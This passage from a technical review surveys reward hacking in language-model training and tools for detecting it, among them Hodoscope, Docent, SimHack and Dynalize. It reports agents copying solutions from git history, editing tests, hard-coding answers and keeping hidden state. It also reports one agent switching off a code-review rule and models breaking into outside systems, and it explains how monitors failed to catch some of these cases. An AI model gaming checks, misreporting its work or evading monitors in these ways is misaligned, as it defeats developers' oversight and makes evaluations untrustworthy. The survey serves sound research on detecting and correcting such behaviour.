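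Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of Mythos Preview for misalignment before letting staff use it widely. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during monitored internal use. This was partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare and partly because the tests included too few long tasks.

### Later reviews in 2026

By September, Anthropic was reporting more about the training environments where problems arose. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, some computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments held out of training. Anthropic audited every computer-use environment and removed the affected ones from future runs.

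Breaking results down by environment is useful in practice because a developer can repair or remove an environment. The same review found that the model remarked more often on being graded in coding environments than in ones designed to teach good behaviour. Its rate was similar to Claude Opus 5's on matched coding tasks.

The reviews still missed serious problems. In cybersecurity tests with accidental internet access, several Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic later assessed four such incidents and looked for a cause in training. One possible cause was biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that its target is real. Researchers found examples in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. This doesn't show where the habit came from, though, because the model may have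 had it before reinforcement learning began.

The same assessment illustrates the risk of relying on a model's own account. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Tags based on actions, such as uploading a software package to a public site, would not depend on what the model wrote about its environment.

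Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. A two-stage search like this makes it practical to look for a known problem in a large collection, but someone must already have identified a sign for the initial scan to look for.

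### Planted biases in a judge

In a normal training run, nobody knows exactly when the reward hacking began, so it is hard to say whether a monitor noticed it promptly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the cause. In rubric-based training, a judge model scores each response against written criteria. They added a bonus for one irrelevant property:

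$$\text{reward}=\text{score from the ordinary judge}+0.5\,b$$

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds the property and 0 otherwise. The properties were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each bonus on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health. They recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when it stopped rising while the reward kept rising.

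They dated the onset of reward hacking to the first step where the average bonus exceeded a threshold and the property appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the property may have been too rare for the model to discover.

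Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether AI monitors could find the onset from the prompts, responses, criteria and total rewards, without seeing the bonus. Their own monitor, an agent, compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis, counted how often the suspected property occurred and narrowed down the step at which it took hold. A simpler monitor looked at three responses from each of 16 steps and judged each step separately.

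| Task | Planted preference | Onset (range across thresholds) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
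| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed format, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected the hacking in all six runs but was less accurate about its onset, with an average error of 33 steps when it used the same underlying model as the best agent. Giving the simple monitor the rewards as well did not reduce its misses. A polite closing phrase looks harmless in a single response, and its spread is visible only when responses from different steps are compared.

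The agent made these estimates from the log of the whole run, including the steps after the hack had taken over, so they aren't early warnings. A live monitor at step 86 would have much less evidence. All six runs contained a hack, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would report a hack in a run without one. Each run also had only one planted bias, and the agent's tools included checks for known kinds of shortcut.

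Wang, Hao and colleagues measured whether each property was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. Properties that were more common in good responses generally emerged as hacks sooner. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and it took more than 450 steps to emerge on either set of tasks. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it suggests that a short test with no sign of hacking is weak evidence that a property won't be hacked later if it starts out more common in bad responses.

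The late hacks also lowered scores the most on each task's benchmarks. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. Some of the affected models' scores hardly fell on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a judge model. The researchers suspect that this judge gave higher scores for the same habits, which would make the benchmark a poor reference signal.

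### Predicting the onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run begins, how soon a hack already known to be possible will take over. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain the hack. That is late by the standards of the planted-bias study, and the network hacks at Anthropic, which occurred in 0.05% of episodes, stayed far below that threshold.

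Deng and colleagues collected data from 325 training runs on programming problems. In one set-up, the prompt mentioned but didn't show the function that would test the solution, so the model could write its own lenient version. In the other, the model could hard-code answers to the example tests it was shown. The runs varied in model size, learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem.

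They found that the initial rate of hacking didn't determine the onset. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach 50%. Their simulator, SimHack, therefore models how hacking spreads. For each problem it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of rollouts B from these probabilities S and updates them:

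$$S_{t+1}\propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns α and β from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of likely onsets.

After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. Its typical error was 11.3%, and its ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Deng and colleagues also predicted each plan's onset from five real runs of that plan. That method had an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies so much between runs of the same plan.

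Using more rollouts per problem tended to make hacking start earlier. If a hack occurs in 1% of rollouts, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking. This may be because the hard problems then come together at the end, when few correct solutions compete with the hack.

The researchers used SimHack to choose four promising orders for the problems, then tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orders. That figure probably overstates the simulator's benefit, because people had designed the four chosen orders to delay hacking, and one of the standard orders put the problems most prone to hacking early. SimHack needs a detector for the hack it is predicting and real runs in the same environment, so it can't forecast an exploit that nobody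 has noticed.

The simulator can also identify the problems from which hacking is most likely to spread. In the set-up with visible examples, many rollouts passed the examples with code that was simply wrong. Deliberate hard-coding was much rarer, yet it eventually dominated training. On SimHack's top-ranked problem, the model returned 580986 for a 5-by-5 grid and 0 for almost everything else. Ranking slices by frequency alone would have placed such cases much lower.

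## Comparing groups of agent transcripts to find unknown exploits

Most monitors for AI agents look for misbehaviour that somebody has already described. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for finding exploits that nobody has described. The tool compares groups of transcripts, such as those of several models on the same tasks, and flags actions that are unusually common in one group. A person then decides whether those actions are a problem. The tool needs no labels, reference answers or list of known hacks.

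### How Hodoscope works

1. Split every transcript into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. Have a language model summarize each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why.
3. Embed the summaries and place them on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a technique that keeps similar items close together.
4. Estimate how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map.
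5. Subtract the average density of the other groups.
6. Colour the map by the result, or use it to put the actions in order for review.

The summaries omit task details. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a web framework, becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file". The same action in a mathematics library gets almost the same summary, so the two appear close together on the map. If the summaries kept these details, the map could group actions by project instead of by behaviour.

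For group g, the density difference at point p on the map is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where K is the number of groups and f̂ is a group's estimated density. The estimate puts a small bell-shaped hill on each action and averages the hills, so a group does not score higher just for having more actions. Suppose that reading a project's version history makes up 17% of one model's actions and 2% of every other model's. That part of the map then shows an excess of about 15 points. If running the tests makes up 20% of every model's actions, it cancels out.

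The order for review starts with the action that has the largest excess. After that, each action i gets the score

$$\text{score}(i)=w(\Delta_g(x_i))\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

where S is the set of actions already chosen, x is an action's position on the map, and w turns the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1. The distance term keeps the reviewer from reading fifty near-copies of the same action. Summarizing and embedding 11,855 actions cost about $35, so a million would cost roughly $3,000.

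### The copied code in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that takes a real software library, removes most of the code and asks an agent to rewrite it. Zhong and colleagues compared the transcripts of 15 models. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, they noticed a cluster of commands for reading the library's version history. They opened a few and saw that the agent was copying the original code from that history.

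The transcripts came from OpenHands, which develops software for coding agents. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the fix, which was to download each library without its earlier history. OpenHands then ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Run time before | Run time after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
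| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5, because the transcripts show the copying and the model took nearly four times as long once it had to write the code itself. The evidence is weaker for the other models. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks, and that after the fix MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer and the other models solved two fewer each. Neubig takes the smaller drops as a sign that these models also used the history to some degree. That is plausible, but a difference of two tasks could also be ordinary variation between runs, and DeepSeek's model got faster after the fix. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human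 supervision* (2026), the tool's announcement, names Claude Opus as another model that copied from the history but gives no scores for it.

Nobody had reported this exploit in Commit0, but similar ones were already known. In September 2025, a bug report for SWE-bench described agents reading future fixes in a project's history. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents on SWE-bench Verified looking up later versions of the code online. A monitor instructed to look for copied solutions might therefore have caught the Commit0 exploit.

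A monitor without such instructions might miss the exploit. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that an agent had used to look up the solution in a SWE-bench project's history. Claude called the command "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after they described the exploit. This is a single example, and the mistake is understandable, since programmers read version histories all the time. In Commit0, such commands were suspicious because of how often one model used them and what it did next.

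### Two known exploits found again

Zhong and colleagues also tried the tool on two exploits that people had already found. One trial used ImpossibleBench, the coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. Zhong and colleagues had built one version of these tasks by changing an expected answer and another by adding a test that contradicts an existing one, for instance by requiring the same function call to return both 4 and 5. They discarded any software repair task that either the original fix or an empty edit could pass.

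Besides editing tests, adding special cases and redefining equality, agents cheated in a fourth way, by keeping hidden records. For example, an agent might count the calls to a function so that the second call returns a different answer from the first.

The Hodoscope test compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary repair tasks with about 26,000 by the same model on the impossible versions. The map showed several kinds of cheating in separate clusters: edited tests, special cases and hidden records. However, two of the three researchers had helped build ImpossibleBench and already knew what these hacks looked like.

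The other test used IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model first evaluated on SWE-bench with future fixes accidentally left in the version history. Zhong and colleagues compared its 4,006 actions with 7,853 by four other models. Commands for reading the history made up only 2% of IQuest-Coder-V1's actions but formed a visible cluster. The researchers report that each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of human review and at most 12 actions.

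### How much reading the comparison saves

To measure the effort more carefully, they wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of each exploit, such as an edit to a test file, and recorded how far down the review order the first clear case appeared. The figures below are averages over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
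| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without using density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Outliers from the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The group comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two, starting with the densest parts of the target group's own map was enough, because the exploits consisted of many nearly identical commands, which form a dense cluster with or without a comparison. On ImpossibleBench, edits to test files were only 1.1% of the actions, and ordinary work was much denser. However, the ImpossibleBench result without the comparison varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 72.

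Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. The older models did about as well as the newer ones, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particularly capable summarizer.

The outlier method clusters the other groups' actions and ranks the target group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. It did worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues used the known answers to choose its settings. A single odd action can be an outlier, whereas Hodoscope looks for places where one group has many actions and the others have few.

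The random figures show how hard each search was to begin with. If m of N actions are clear cases, the first one appears in a random order at an average position of

$$\frac{N+1}{m+1}$$

For Commit0, 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions fit the rule, so a person reading that model's actions in random order would come across the exploit at position 5.7 on average. The harder part was realizing that a common command was a sign of cheating. The rank doesn't measure this, because it counts a case as found as soon as it appears in the list. The ranks therefore probably understate how much the cluster on the map helped with recognition.

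The ranks also apply only if the reviewer is looking at the right group, because Zhong and colleagues measured them within the group that contained the exploit. A reviewer who has 15 models and suspects none of them might have to read the top of 15 lists.

### When the comparison misleads

Many distinctive clusters are harmless. For example, one model may tend to search for a function by name, while another reads whole files. Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave the reviewer to judge which clusters are harmless, and they report no false-positive rate. The nearest figure is the average number of clear cases among the first 20 actions, which was 5.6 on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. About 19 of the first 20 actions on the last two were not clear cases, but these may not all be false positives, because the strict rules miss some kinds of cheating and the actions are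 deliberately ordered to move on to other behaviour.

They also did not test how often a reviewer sees a problem when there is none. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so the differences between the groups add up to 0. Unless the densities are identical, some region must show an excess, just as some slice must have the lowest accuracy. A developer could measure how large an excess chance alone produces by shuffling whole transcripts between the groups and redrawing the map. That would help rule out chance as the cause of an excess, but not a real difference in style.

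If every model uses an exploit equally often, no model shows an excess. In the Commit0 comparison, reading the history made up about 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions. The excess would still have been about 12 points if four of the other 14 models had done it as often and the rest never had, but zero if all 14 had. Hodoscope gives an action with no excess a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the most distinctive action, so a shared exploit would probably come up later than in a random order.

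The remedy is to use a different comparison, such as an older model or the same model on other tasks. Changing the conditions can also create a contrast. In ImpossibleBench, changing the instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of contest problems from 92% to 1%, so the transcripts from before and after that change would be good groups to compare.

Models that cheat equally often may cheat in different ways. On the contradictory repair tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of cheating more than 14% of the time, while Claude models edited the tests in over 79% of cases. Comparing the two groups' transcripts could therefore reveal the hidden records and special cases, although some of the test edits would cancel out because both groups make them.

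A hack that occurs in only one run may be too rare to form a cluster. Hodoscope also analyzes only tool use, so it would probably miss an agent that does its work normally and then makes a false claim in its final message.

### Starting from a question

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, instead starts with a user's question. A language model searches every transcript for the answer and groups the results (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Docent*). The user can then change one step of a transcript and rerun the agent from there.

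Asking why GPT-4o got stuck on InterCode, a set of beginner hacking puzzles, revealed that many of the programs it tried to use were missing. Installing them and allowing internet access raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%. A search for "unintended shortcuts" on Cybench, a harder set of puzzles, found a task in which a set-up file contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed all ten attempts at that task once it could no longer see the answer.

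Broad questions can uncover problems that nobody has listed. When Meng and colleagues asked whether GPT-4o had ever done anything irrelevant, Docent returned ten examples of gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts". But to ask that question, they had to suspect that the model might produce something irrelevant, and they acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives.

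Counting a behaviour requires a more precise question. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the Docent team examined 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours: overstating success, and weakening the checks on the agent's own work. They refined their instructions for each in stages:

1. Claude Fable turned a short description and some examples into a detailed rubric, which the researchers edited.
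2. They applied the rubric to 100 random sessions, read cases it had marked as severe, and rewrote it.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol argued that each severe case was innocent, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

Claude Opus 5 then served as the judge. In the public part of the data, it found severe weakening of checks in 1.9% of sessions and severe overstatement in 1.8%. In one case, an agent switched off the rule that another person must approve its code, merged the code and switched the rule back on.

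The refinement mainly targeted false alarms, so the true rates could be higher. The rates also depend on which users are in the data. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules to break. Separate rates for sessions with and without such rules would be more informative than the overall rate. The team also warns against using the figures to compare models, because people gave the models different tasks. Hodoscope would have the same problem when comparing groups of transcripts from ordinary use.

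In June 2026, Transluce introduced analysis plans, which set out each step of these analyses for a person to inspect. Coding agents can now do much of the work, but *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that they may misread the data or pick convenient examples, and that such mistakes don't show in the final report. In a plan, query steps select and count transcripts with fixed database commands, and reading steps apply a language model to what the query returns. The user can require approval before a reading step runs.

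In a demonstration, a plan selected 200 successful runs from SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark, and had GPT-5.5 check each for cheating. Finding examples of cheating took about 15 minutes. A plan lets readers check how someone produced a number, but not whether the judge model was right.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of search against human labels. They wrote scanners for four problems: access to the answers, broken tools, tasks that an agent can solve by guessing, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. However, the scanners overlooked some cases, and their performance varied between benchmarks and models. The reviewers could see the scanners' results when they labelled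 the 742 test transcripts, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

A clean result from a scanner is informative only if the scanner can recognize the problem. If it catches only a fraction s of the flawed transcripts, the earlier formula for the chance that n audits find nothing becomes

$$(1-ps)^n$$

With p at 5% and s at 50%, ruling out the flaw with 95% confidence takes about 120 transcripts with no findings. If the question doesn't cover an exploit, s may be close to zero, and then no number of transcripts is enough.

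### Using a discovery to improve a judge

Comparing groups of transcripts can suggest what to look for, and a judge can then count it in every transcript. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges do better when they read transcripts in groups, which suggests that comparison can also help judges recognize exploits.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. They picked six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters and added them to the judge's instructions, which already prohibited modifying tests.

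| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Hacks caught without examples | Hacks caught with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The last two columns use a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs. The judge with the largest gain in AUC, 6.5 points, still caught nothing at that threshold. Only GPT-4.1 became clearly more useful. The best judge became much worse, perhaps because the examples made it more likely to miss other kinds of cheating. Developers who use strong judges should therefore test such examples before relying on them, or ask the judge a separate question about each discovered exploit.

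ImpossibleBench is also a poor test of the main benefit, because most judges already classify editing a test as cheating. The git-history exploit would be a better test, since Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict once it had a description. Nobody has measured that effect over many transcripts.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meerkat, a tool that combines the approaches differently. Meerkat starts with a written rule, such as a ban on cheating. It clusters the transcripts, then gives the rule and the clusters to an AI agent, which decides where to look more closely. An agent without the clusters often failed on large collections.

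Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, about four times the rate in earlier audits. It also found that the developers of the top entry on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, had cheated by giving their agent files that contained correct answers, which the agent then used. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and it dropped to 14th place.

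## Correcting the objective with what was found

Correcting a leaderboard fixes the ranking, but developers have to change the training to change the model's behaviour. They can repair the environment that allowed the exploit, retrain the reward model, penalize the unwanted behaviour, or stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Repairing the environment or stopping the run

Repairing the task works well for loopholes, because a model can't gain reward from an exploit that no longer works. Xiaomi did this with its coding tasks for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its agents had been passing tests by finding the published fix, for instance by installing a newer version of the software and copying from it. Xiaomi deleted later code history and leftover build files, and cut off network access to the fixes. It then had a "hack agent" attack the repaired tasks, closed the holes the agent found,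 and repeated this until the agent found no more. Many of the agent's exploits had never come up in training.

One round of repair is rarely enough. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three frontier models to hack 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, and the models succeeded on 22%. Some tasks had several exploits, so blocking one could leave others open.

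Xiaomi therefore also checked rollouts during training, and set a rollout's reward to zero when a grader confirmed that it depended on a leaked answer. Suppose four of 16 rollouts pass and one of them is a hack. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, zeroing the hack's reward lowers its advantage from 0.75 to −0.19, so training discourages it. If the hack is the only rollout that passes, its advantage drops from 0.94 to zero, so training only stops encouraging it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a milder policy of leaving confirmed hacks out of training.

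Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout Xiaomi's final run. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean almost 500 hacks per step, not counting any the grader missed.

Stopping the run makes sense when the model has already learned something serious, since removing the reward for a habit doesn't necessarily remove the habit. The developer loses the computation since the last good checkpoint and still has to fix the cause before restarting. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the reward that caused the habit and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. A prompt instruction is a reasonable patch for a verbal tic, but it would be a poor one for a model that had learned to get around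 access restrictions.

### How Dynalize adds penalties during training

A fault in a reward model can't be fixed by closing a loophole in the environment. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) introduce Dynalize, which adds penalties without interrupting training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling patients and, separately, to write short stories. The reward model for counselling had learned from psychologists' preferences, and the one for stories had learned from readers' preferences.

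Each training step produces 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, Dynalize does the following:

1. It picks two rollouts at random from each of 16 groups, 32 in total.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, reads them with their reward-model scores and looks for flaws in the responses that scored above their group's average.
3. It writes each flaw as a rule that a judge can check on a single response, and cites examples from at least two groups.
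4. A second check discards rules that overlap with existing ones, and at most one new penalty takes effect.

A smaller judge model then checks every rollout against all the active penalties. Each penalty that applies lowers the response's reward by the same amount:

$$\text{reward}=s-\lambda\,(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_m)$$

where s is the reward model's score, m is the number of penalties active at that step, and hⱼ is 1 if the judge finds behaviour j and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is 0.5. By the usual formula for reward models, half a point corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%, so a response with one flaw has to beat a clean one by more than that to earn a higher reward.

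Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the rollouts sampled at a step triggers it. If this rule covers all 512 rollouts, a behaviour that has fallen to 0.2% of rollouts has a 36% chance of losing its penalty at any given step. The behaviour can then return, although GLM 5.2 can propose the penalty again, as it did with one for overlong stories.

Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone for 200 steps. They measured quality with two benchmarks not used in the reward.

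| | Counselling: reward model only | Counselling: Dynalize | Stories: reward model only | Stories: Dynalize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Final benchmark score | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward-model score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the story scale from 0 to 100. Dynalize did better on both benchmarks despite a lower reward-model score, which would be expected if exploits accounted for part of the higher reward-model score.

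Stopping early would have achieved much of the same benefit, since the best checkpoints without penalties recover nearly three-quarters of Dynalize's final advantage. But a developer needs an outside benchmark to identify those checkpoints, and the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the responses on both benchmarks, so it may have favoured responses without the flaws those penalties targeted. Two other judge models confirmed the counselling result, but no other model checked the story result. About half of the counselling gain came from one of the five criteria, which marks down repetitive and formulaic replies. Scores on the other four rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points. Each comparison appears to involve only one run with penalties and one without.

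After training without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty covered it. Repetition also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of the story run without penalties, 59% of the reasoning named the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%.

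### What a sample of 32 misses

GLM 5.2 reads only 32 of the 2,560 rollouts produced in each five-step round. Suppose a behaviour occurs independently in a fraction p of rollouts. The chance that a sampled pair contains it is q = 1 − (1 − p)², and the chance that at least two of the 16 pairs do is

$$1-(1-q)^{16}-16\,q\,(1-q)^{15}$$

| Share of rollouts with the behaviour | Chance of qualifying in one round | Chance of qualifying at least once in 40 rounds |
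| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 1% | 4% | 80% |
| 5% | 47% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 84% | Nearly 100% |

These figures are upper limits, because GLM 5.2 also has to detect the behaviour and each round adds only one penalty. At 1%, a behaviour takes about 25 rounds on average to qualify, or 127 training steps, and it may spread or become entrenched in the meantime. The attempts to get around network restrictions that Anthropic found in 0.05% of its training episodes would qualify about once in 8,000 rounds.

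The independence assumption also overstates the method's chance of detecting a behaviour confined to a slice. If the behaviour appears in every response to 1% of the prompts and nowhere else, its overall share is still 1%, but the chance of qualifying in a round falls from 4% to 1.1%. Dynalize is therefore better at catching behaviours spread across prompts than failures concentrated in a rare group. A developer could cluster all the rollouts first and have GLM 5.2 read a few from each cluster, though Baldo and colleagues didn't try this.

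### Retraining the reward model on the findings

Penalties require a judge to read every rollout for the rest of the run. Retraining the reward model would avoid that and could also benefit later runs. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling, using the rollouts that Dynalize had flagged. They paired replies that triggered a penalty with penalty-free replies to the same prompt that scored in the top quarter on the original reward model. This added about 15,000 pairs to a training set of about 30,000.

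The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the original, at 78.61% against 78.48%. When the researchers trained a counselling model on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Dynalize found 15 penalties in a run with the new reward model, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20.

Their two lists overlap more than that description suggests. Both include asking several questions at once, under the same name, and both include restating the patient's message and offering a menu of answers, in slightly different words. Retraining apparently left some of the old biases in place. Other penalties are new, including one for ending a conversation with just "Night." Such a short reply is nearly the opposite of the padding many of the original penalties targeted. The new pairs may have taught the reward model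 to favour short replies, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Reward bias substitution

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that replace one bias with another. The title refers to cases where correcting one bias changes another irrelevant feature of the trained model's responses and does not improve their true quality.

They demonstrated it with the best-known bias, length. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model with the triple-space bias. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They tried three values of λ, with four training runs each, and tested the results on questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA (free-form answers) and MMLU (multiple choice).

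| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but free-form accuracy fell by 15 points while the model's stated confidence rose. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them and considered the penalty a success.

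There is weaker evidence that the model began exploiting confidence instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models favour confident answers and that shortening an answer removes its hedges, but they didn't test whether the trained model's reward depended more on confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from the fall in accuracy, so the model mainly became wrong more often. The penalty was also strong, subtracting eight points from the reward per 100 tokens at λ = 8, whereas triple spaces added about one. At λ = 4 the harmful changes were too small to be clear with four runs, and even at λ = 8 the 95% interval for free-form accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

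Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every response is known. In a simplified version of their proof, the reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. Removing length from the reward changes the trained model's averages by

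$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}$$

where the covariances describe how the features vary together in the starting model's responses, and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point. If the starting model's longer answers hedge more, the first covariance is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its longer answers are also better, quality falls. A fixed test set from another source doesn't contain these covariances. The same corrected reward model, with the same test scores, can therefore improve one starting model and harm another. This also helps explain why the 78.61% accuracy of the retrained counselling model's reward said so little about how training would turn out.

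A survey of 30 published corrections found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. It recommends optimizing against the corrected reward, either in a short training run or by picking the highest-scoring of several responses, and then measuring features that the correction didn't target. These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and the test should cover at least two starting models. Even then, a clean result applies only to the features measured.

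The same test would be worth running for Dynalize, because two of its counselling penalties discourage hedging. The benchmark's score for clinical accuracy rose, which is reassuring, but Baldo and colleagues did not measure whether the model became overconfident.

### Keeping some measurements out of training

Once a detector shapes the reward, it becomes part of the proxy objective. Training then favours behaviour that the detector misses, so fewer alarms can mean either that the unwanted behaviour has stopped or that the detector no longer detects it. Jiang and colleagues call this a feedback loop, because optimization changes the behaviour that the detector has to find.

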